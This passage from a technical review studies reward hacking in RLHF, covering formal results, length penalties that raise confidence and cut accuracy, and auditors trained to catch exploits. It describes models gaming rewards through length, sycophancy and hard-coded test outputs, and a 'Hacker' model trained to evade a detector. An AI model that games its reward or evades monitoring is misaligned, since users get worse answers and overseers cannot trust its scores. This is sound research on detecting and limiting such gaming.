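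Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that already score well on the proxy.

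So a partial repair never makes a reward safe in this sense. A reward model that overvalues both length and confidence is still hackable after a perfect correction for length.

But this standard is very demanding, because a proxy fails it if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that this weakens their practical conclusions. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which optimising hand-built faulty proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

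Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict definition: reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets lower true reward than a base policy, which in RLHF would naturally be the reference policy. Under this definition, a reward can be imperfect without being hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its method yields rewards that are not hackable in this sense.

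However, relocated gaming may not count as reward hacking under the weaker definition. Suppose training raises true reward by 1.5 points with the original proxy and by only 1 point with the corrected one. Both policies beat the reference policy, so neither counts as reward hacking, even though the correction made the result worse. Lamparth and colleagues therefore compare the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the edited one.

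### What happens to things the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a different fault, in which the reward omits something the designer values. A limited resource forces trade-offs between everything the designer values, including what the reward omits.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by keeping the sum of the squares of the four quantities at or below 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

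Suppose that no quantity can fall below zero. The best allocation is then 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system starts with revenue at 1, engagement at 3, and diversity and well-being at about 6.7 each, the total is 17.4. Optimising a proxy that adds only revenue and engagement shifts the allocation towards those two, and the total may rise at first because both started low. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero, which gives a total of only 14.1.

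Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every quantity the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted quantity slightly and use the freed resource for something the proxy rewards. They also show that, roughly, optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage if no gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited loss of one quantity, and if the omitted quantity can fall far enough.

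A length penalty makes tokens scarce, so a policy trained with one will cut whatever adds the least reward per token. That may be padding, but it may also be a caveat or a step of reasoning that the reward model undervalues.

However, the same model gives some support to editing rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who replaces the proxy at regular intervals can gain value, even under adversarial assumptions about how the system behaves between replacements. Developers who revise a reward after each round of training do something similar. But the designer in the model chooses each new proxy based on how the resource is currently divided, whereas a developer who tracks only length cannot see what other qualities the responses lost as they became shorter.

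### Possible outcomes of an edit

Lamparth and colleagues classify edits by whether average true reward changed between the two optimised policies, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
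| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The table omits changes in features that contribute to true reward. If answers become better organised after a length correction, for example, that isn't a concern.

Overcorrection has two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or the targeted feature may carry real information about quality, so that removing any of it does harm. Lamparth and colleagues suggest telling these apart by applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves true reward, the full correction was too strong.

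The right-hand column is broader than its labels suggest, because it includes falls in another spurious feature as well as rises. In the simulated cases that Lamparth and colleagues label as substitution, the second spurious feature falls along with the first. These cases don't show gaming moving elsewhere in the ordinary sense, which would require the second feature to rise.

A small example based on their closed-form model shows when it does. Describe each answer by its quality $Q$, length $L$ and confidence $C$, and measure each as a distance from the reference policy's average. Assume that the three follow a joint normal distribution in which each has variance 1. For a normal distribution and a linear reward, the optimal policy's exponential weighting moves the averages and leaves the spread unchanged. Each average moves by

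$$\text{shift in feature } j = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \mathrm{cov}(j,k)\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the reward. A feature therefore moves because of its own reward and also because of rewards for anything correlated with it.

Let $\beta = 1$, let true reward be $Q$, and let the proxy be $Q + L + 0.5C$. Suppose that longer answers in the reference policy tend to be better and less confident, with $\mathrm{cov}(Q,L) = 0.5$, $\mathrm{cov}(L,C) = -0.5$ and $\mathrm{cov}(Q,C) = 0$. The shifts are

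$$\begin{aligned} Q&: \; 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5\\ L&: \; 0.5 + 1 - 0.25 = 1.25\\ C&: \; 0 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 \end{aligned}$$

The proxy rewards confidence, but the policy is no more confident than before because the reward for length cancels the effect. If the developer removes length from the proxy, the shifts become 1 for quality, 0.25 for length and 0.5 for confidence. Answers are then shorter, but their quality is lower and the policy is more confident because the reward for confidence is no longer cancelled.

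Changing only the correlations produces every outcome in the classification. In each row below, the developer makes the same edit to the same proxy.

| Outcome | cov(Q,L) | cov(L,C) | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.25 → −0.75 | 0 → 0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
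| Neutral substitution | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.75 → −0.25 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Overcorrection | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.5 |

Length falls by exactly 1 in every row, so a developer who measured only length would see six identical successes. The changes in quality and confidence depend on how each correlates with length under the reference policy. If longer answers were better on average, for example, rewarding length had been raising quality by accident, and the edit removes that benefit. Because the correlations depend on the reference policy, the same correction can help one language model and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these outcomes.

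Quality falls in the last row partly because $\beta$ is held fixed. Taking length out makes the reward weaker overall, so the policy moves less, and its KL divergence from the reference policy drops from 1.375 nats to 0.625. A developer could lower $\beta$ to about 0.67 to let the policy move as far as it did before. Almost all the lost quality would then return, with a shift of about 1.48, but the shift in confidence would rise further, to about 0.74. The shift in length would be about 0.37.

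If the developer removed both length and confidence and again allowed the original distance, quality would rise by 1.66, more than with the uncorrected proxy. The problem in this example therefore comes from partial correction, and real reward models have more spurious features than anyone has listed. Lamparth and colleagues accept that correcting several biases together is worthwhile, but note that even a careful test can rule out substitution only among the features the developer chose to measure.

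### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in an actual training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The scores came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

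They trained policies with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds per setting, 600 steps and a KL coefficient of 0.02. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also measured the policies' stated confidence and how often the policies gave in to a user who disagreed.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
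|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | unchanged | unchanged |
| Sycophancy | no significant change | no significant change |

AUROC is the chance that a policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means its confidence is uninformative. With the strongest penalty, the policy answered 15 fewer of every 100 trivia questions correctly but stated slightly more confidence, and that confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right.

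In the runs without a penalty, confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the changes, not RLHF by itself. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as a stand-in for true reward and classify the result as harmful substitution.

The harm is clear, but it is less clear that gaming moved from length to confidence. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and brevity alone might explain much of the fall. A model that answers in fewer words has less room to recall related facts or work towards an answer. Multiple-choice questions need little such room, which would fit the unchanged MMLU score. Brevity might also explain the higher confidence, even if the reward did not favour confidence, because the policy could have shortened its answers by leaving out doubts. Lamparth and colleagues themselves expect a length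 penalty to discourage hedging.

One way to separate these explanations would be to tell the original model to answer in about 170 tokens, without further training. If its accuracy fell and its confidence rose by similar amounts, brevity alone could explain the result. If not, the reward for confidence would be the more likely cause. Another test would be to penalise length and unwarranted confidence together and see whether accuracy recovers.

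The penalty was also crude. With $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another loses 8 points relative to it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 8-point lead means that over 99.9% of people should prefer the higher-scoring answer. The researchers fixed $\lambda$ in advance and did not estimate how much the reward model favoured length. It may not have favoured length at all, since Fein and colleagues found a bias against long answers in several newer reward models. If it did not favour length, the penalty looks more like an overcorrection than the repair of a bias.

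This is a single experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model with one reward model. A larger policy might keep its accuracy in fewer words, and a correction like FiMi-RM, which fits the penalty to the measured bias, might avoid the damage, but nobody has yet shown this for confidence. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. The experiment does show that a developer could watch length fall, see an unchanged MMLU score, and miss a large loss of factual accuracy.

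### Do length and sycophancy trade off?

The gaming may also move to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether length and sycophancy are correlated, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and examined 14,375 open-ended replies from eight language models. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed the poster.

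Replies that endorsed the post's author were on average 124.5 characters shorter, or about twenty words, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). This makes sense because telling someone they behaved badly usually takes more explaining than agreeing with them. When the researchers separately asked the models for a simple verdict, they found no reliable link with length (a difference of 15 characters, with a confidence interval that just included zero).

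If shorter replies tend to be more sycophantic, a length penalty could make a policy more sycophantic. But the GRPO experiment, the only direct test so far, found no significant change in sycophancy when the penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens. The two studies measured different behaviors, siding with someone in a personal conflict and abandoning an answer under pressure. Still, a correlation among existing replies shows only that one flaw could replace the other.

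### Exploits that rise and fall together

The correlations can also help a developer. In the normal model above, if length and confidence were positively correlated, removing the reward for length would lower confidence too. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results of this kind for sycophancy, excessive length, and code that games its tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

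They first trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means. Alongside it they trained a small classifier, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal numbers. The Hacker lost reward whenever the Auditor flagged its answers, so training pushed it toward exploits that were harder to detect, and they kept training the Auditor on the exploits it missed.

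Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so the researchers had to select likely ones. For each prompt, they found the direction from the answer people rejected to the one they preferred in the reward model's internal representations. They treated a Hacker answer as a likely exploit if it scored above the preferred answer but lay in a different direction.

They then trained a new policy by RLHF with the score

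$$\tilde R_{\text{gated}} = \tilde R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and $\gamma$ sets how severe the discount is. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one that it rates at 0.2 keeps 4%.

Gaming spread from one task to another. A Hacker that trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, with a rate of 58.7% compared with 36.2% before training, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy directly. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Protection spread as well:

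| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor (ordinary RLHF) | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Every Auditor reduced all three kinds of gaming, including those it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on length cut sycophancy by 30 percentage points, almost as much as one trained on sycophancy. Transfer to and from code gaming was weaker. Beigi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the reward model's internal representations, where sycophantic and overlong answers lie close together and code gaming lies further away.

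These results don't contradict the GRPO experiment, because the two remedies work differently. A length penalty penalizes every token, whether useful or not. The Auditor lowers the reward for answers that resemble known exploits, so it can target several kinds of exploit at once and leave a long but useful answer alone. The quality measures support this explanation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the Auditor for length cut the average answer from 341 tokens to 157, while agreement with reference summaries rose slightly. The Auditor for sycophancy cut the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 36.4%, while helpfulness fell only from 79.2 to 78.6.

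The Auditor may have partly learned to recognise the style of a heavily optimised model. It was trained to tell human-preferred answers from the Hacker's output, and the two could differ in style even though they came from the same kinds of prompts. An Auditor that relied partly on style would also appear to transfer between tasks. It is also not obvious what the Auditor detects in sycophantic answers, since Fein and colleagues found that their reward models barely distinguished agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one.

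Beigi and colleagues also used the Hacker's exploits to retrain the reward model. This helped less, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and code gaming at 32.3% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 36.4% and 18.4% with the Auditor. They argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually learn to exploit, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. But they froze the Auditor before training the new policy, so it was also a one-time fix. They expect it to hold because it had already faced a Hacker optimized to evade it, which is plausible for runs of similar length but untested for much longer ones.

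The method also depends on the human comparisons. If people consistently preferred confident answers, confidence would lie along the direction that the researchers used to define genuine improvement, and the Auditor would tend not to flag it. Beigi and colleagues list faults in the preference data among the problems their method may miss. They did not measure confidence, the feature that rose in the GRPO experiment, so their policies may have become more confident while the three measured kinds of gaming declined.

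## The case that how hard the reward is optimised matters more than the metric

A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons will overrate some answers, and a correction removes only the errors that developers know about. Some researchers therefore put more weight on limiting how strongly training optimises the policy for the reward. Developers can stop training early, increase the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or give little extra reward for very high scores. They can use these methods without knowing which features the reward model overrates. If this position is right, even a corrected reward will fail under strong enough optimisation, though light optimisation can still produce good results from a flawed one.

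### Why true reward rises before it falls

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action, so each reward function points in a fixed direction in the space of policies. That space has flat walls because no probability can fall below zero. Training on the proxy reward moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a wall, it can only slide along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower true reward.

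A prompt with three possible answers is enough to show the effect:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right and concise | 3 | 2 |
| Right but padded | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, so that both rewards average 1.67. The steepest increase in proxy reward comes from shifting probability from the wrong answer to the other two. When the wrong answer's probability reaches zero, the policy gives the concise answer 40% of the time and the padded one 60%, for a proxy reward of 2.6 and a true reward of 2.4. From there, the proxy reward can rise only if the policy replaces concise answers with padded ones. By the end of training, the policy always gives the padded answer, for a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 2.

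Each time the policy reaches another limit on what it can achieve, it has to turn further from the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why true reward is more likely to fall late in training than early.

### A rule for stopping

The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designers think could separate the proxy from the true reward, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is currently moving. The true reward may point up to $\varphi + \theta$ away from that movement, so it could be falling once the sum exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as stopping when

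$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\|\tilde R\|$$

where $\|\tilde R\|$ is the gain per unit of distance when no wall is in the way. In the example, the two rewards are 38 degrees apart, so a designer who knew this would stop once $\varphi$ passed 52 degrees. Movement along the wall has $\varphi = 71$ degrees, so the rule stops training at the wall, where true reward is 2.4. A designer who wrongly believed that the rewards were at most 15 degrees apart would carry on and end at 2.

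Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within the angle $\theta$ can fall before the stopping point. They tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and branching trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment and reward. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward might fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. In the example, if the extra text were useful and the true reward equalled the proxy, a designer who allowed for 38 degrees would still stop at 2.6 instead of reaching 3.

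In about four-fifths of the tests, fully optimising an imperfect proxy did not reduce true reward, so harm is common but not inevitable. The quality of the metric still mattered. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small, true reward was less likely to fall, and stopping early gave up less of it. None of the tests used a language model. Developers would have to estimate the angle for one, perhaps from expert judgements of a sample of answers. If their estimate is too small, stopping early is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall in true reward.

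### When a KL penalty fails

RLHF usually restrains optimisation with a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance from the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

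Suppose the proxy overrates a fraction $q = 1/t^2$ of the reference policy's answers by more than $t$ points. A new policy raises the total probability of those answers to $p = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and leaves the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged. Its proxy reward rises by at least about $t \times 1/\sqrt{t} = \sqrt{t}$, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is $p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$.

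| Error, $t$ | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | Minimum gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | about 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.02 |

The gain grows from row to row while the penalty shrinks. In the last row, 99.9% of the answers come from the same distribution as before, so users would notice almost no difference, yet the proxy reward has risen by 1,000 points. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy could raise the average error by at most 0.2 points for the same penalty of 0.02 nats.

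This result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. More encouragingly, they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, loosening the penalty raises true reward without limit, as long as true reward has no upper bound.

That result seems to conflict with the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality. In a variant of one of their examples, true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the answers that score above 6 are middling ones with a large error. However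 high a developer sets the threshold, the average true reward of the selected answers cannot rise much above 1.

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real reward models have. The scores looked roughly normal. They also ran an automated search for text that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, while its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13 nats. Heavy tails therefore seem a poor explanation for gaming in current chat models, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. Errors that depend on quality are a more plausible explanation, and a KL penalty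 gives no guarantee against those either.

### Penalising rare answers more heavily

*Correlated Proxies* starts from how designers choose a reward and derives a different penalty. Designers usually pick a reward that tracks what they want in behaviour they have seen. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the reference policy's answers. The two rewards can differ by any amount on answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

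This is enough to give a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that has variance 1 and no correlation with true reward. Moving from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi$ can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

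Subtracting this worst case from the proxy's gain gives

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For example, if $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation at $\chi^2 = 1$ guarantees a true gain of at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. If more training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 but $\chi^2$ to 4, the bracket becomes $1.1 - 1.2$, which is negative, so no true gain is guaranteed. The paper therefore proposes training on the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker.

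KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. Chi-squared divergence therefore gives a much larger penalty when answers that were very rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ become more common. In the heavy-tailed example, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three rows, so it grows as fast as the proxy reward, and a large enough penalty removes the incentive. The guarantee does not strictly cover this example, because the errors in it have infinite variance and their correlation is therefore undefined.

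The researchers tested both penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 over five runs, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. These results strongly support using a penalty but only weakly support choosing chi-squared over KL, since the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do. They did not train a policy on the larger reward model directly, because they found that a policy could hack it too.

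In tasks with many steps, it also matters whether the penalty compares the policy's individual choices with those of the reference policy, or compares the states that the two policies reach. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient under a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less at each step barely changes any single dose, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the states reached improved on the reference policy, but penalties on each choice did not. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but may differ in a long conversation.

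### Making high scores worth less

Developers can also weaken the incentive inside the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score with

$$\tilde R_{\text{bounded}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the reference policy. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the predicted chance that a person prefers the new answer to the reference answer. Raising the lead over the reference answer from 0 to 2 points earns 0.38, but raising it from 5 to 10 earns only 0.007.

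Bounding the reward changes the metric but corrects none of its mistakes. The bounded reward ranks answers to a prompt exactly as the original does, so a padded answer that beat a concise one before still beats it. Bounding can still change the optimal policy greatly. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and score 10 and 5 points above the reference answer. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the optimal policy would favour the first answer by a factor of $e^{1000}$ under the original reward, but by a factor of less than 4 under the bounded one.

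Fu and colleagues compared this method with seven others on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. The table shows some of the results.

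| Reward used in training | Length-adjusted win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Average of five reward models' parameters | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Bounded score | 70.8% | 1,207 |

ODIN is meant to correct for length, yet the policy trained on it wrote the longest answers of all. This is good evidence that a corrected metric can fail when it is optimised hard. But the KL penalty was weak, and ODIN might have done better with a stronger one. In a separate test with the original score, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Averaging the parameters of five reward models, which changes the metric, also helped a great deal under the same weak penalty.

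Simple rescaling did almost as well as the bounded score. Since shrinking the scores acts like raising $\beta$, much of the improvement probably came from weaker optimisation rather than the shape of the curve.

Some of the bounded score's benefit also came from steadier training. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B on a different dataset with the original score, the win rate fell to zero and the proxy reward collapsed. A policy that is gaming its reward should keep the proxy high, so this looks more like a training failure. The bounded score prevented the collapse. Its benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise, and on Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse under either reward.

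Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method did little to improve the best checkpoint of each run. The method's main benefit is that true quality stays high for longer, so exactly when training stops matters less. The training reward also levels off during this period, which tells developers when they can stop, without further evaluations.

Bounding the reward suits chat better than tasks where extreme outcomes can occur. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were bounded.

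### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that gaming also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Gaming therefore does not come only from a policy exploiting mistakes in such a model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

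As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in the distance $d$ fitted them about as well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy, and two people disagree about which of the first two is better. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives those two answers. A policy that gives each of them 1% and gives 98% to the third, which nobody has judged, therefore fits the data as well as one that gives the first two 50% each.

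DPO always rewards a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers, while its variant IPO aims for a fixed gap. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and overoptimised less, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation. A length correction did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that the policies' implicit rewards tracked length more closely when the KL budget was small, which counts against relying on limiting optimisation alone. They suggest that a policy that can change only a little learns simple features first. If so, a tight limit may keep a policy close to its starting point while making length a larger share of what it learns.

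They also found that training statistics were a poor guide to when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy on the comparisons nor the training loss predicted the win rate. Developers who use these methods therefore have to judge the policy's own answers during training.

### What restraint leaves unchanged

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several forms of restraint on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with the strength of each method tuned for each model size. Training with no restraint usually gave only a modest improvement over the starting model. A KL penalty did better, and periodically resetting the reference policy to a more recent version of the trained policy sometimes helped. Gradient regularisation favours policies whose reward is less sensitive to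 small changes in their parameters. It worked best in most settings, without any KL penalty. With the strongest reward model, however, gaming was less common and resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation, so the best form of restraint seems to depend on the quality of the reward.

Weaker optimisation does not make the proxy a better target. In the normal model from the previous section, doubling $\beta$ halves both the gain in quality and the increase in length, so the ratio of padding to improvement stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, states that weaker optimisation cannot repair an unreliable reward and that a reshaped reward cannot withstand excessive optimisation. It recommends combining weaker optimisation with a reshaped reward.

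The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested reduced factual accuracy even with a KL penalty in place. A stronger KL penalty might have limited the drop, but it would also have restricted the policy's useful learning.

Choosing how hard to optimise a proxy reward also requires some knowledge of the true reward. The stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, the chi-squared guarantee requires their correlation, and developers normally tune a KL penalty by checking which setting produces the best answers. For chat models, these checks depend on human judgements or on models trained to imitate them. If the judges share a preference with the reward model, a policy can therefore look better while it is gaming its reward.

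## Whether the fault lies in the human feedback

Human feedback may be at fault in two ways, which need different fixes. People may themselves prefer long, confident or flattering answers, in which case a more accurate reward model only copies that preference more closely. Or people may judge well, but the comparisons developers ask them to make may not show what criteria they are using.

### What comparisons can reveal

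Suppose that every answer is either correct or wrong and either long or short. In the training comparisons, all the correct answers happen to be long and all the wrong ones short, and people choose the correct answer 88% of the time. At least three reward functions fit these choices:

| Reward function | Predicted preference for a correct long answer over a wrong short one | Predicted preference for a correct short answer over a wrong long one |
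|---|---|---|
| 2 points for being correct | 88% | 88% |
| 1 point for being correct, 1 for being long | 88% | 50% |
| 2 points for being long | 88% | 12% |

All three functions give every recorded choice the same probability, so this is a case of the ambiguity that Lamparth and colleagues stress. Only comparisons in which the longer answer is not also the more correct one can resolve it. If one pair in a hundred has a correct short answer and a wrong long one, 10,000 comparisons contain about 100 such pairs, enough to estimate people's preference to within roughly 10 percentage points.

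Suppose a developer collects many more of these pairs and finds that people choose the correct short answer only half the time. The second function then describes people's choices accurately, but nobody yet knows whether it should give a point for length. The longer answers may contain explanations that readers can use, or raters may mistake length for effort. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence about true reward to tell which is right.

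### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for preferences of this kind in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. From these comparisons, they correctly predicted which answer people had chosen in 71% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

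With the other features held fixed, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

A 56% chance of winning is only six points above even, but it corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would give an answer with that advantage about 11 times as often as an otherwise equal one.

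Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-n produced more truthful answers when the researchers gave the same reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could evidently distinguish true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores suggested, so inability to do so was only part of the problem.

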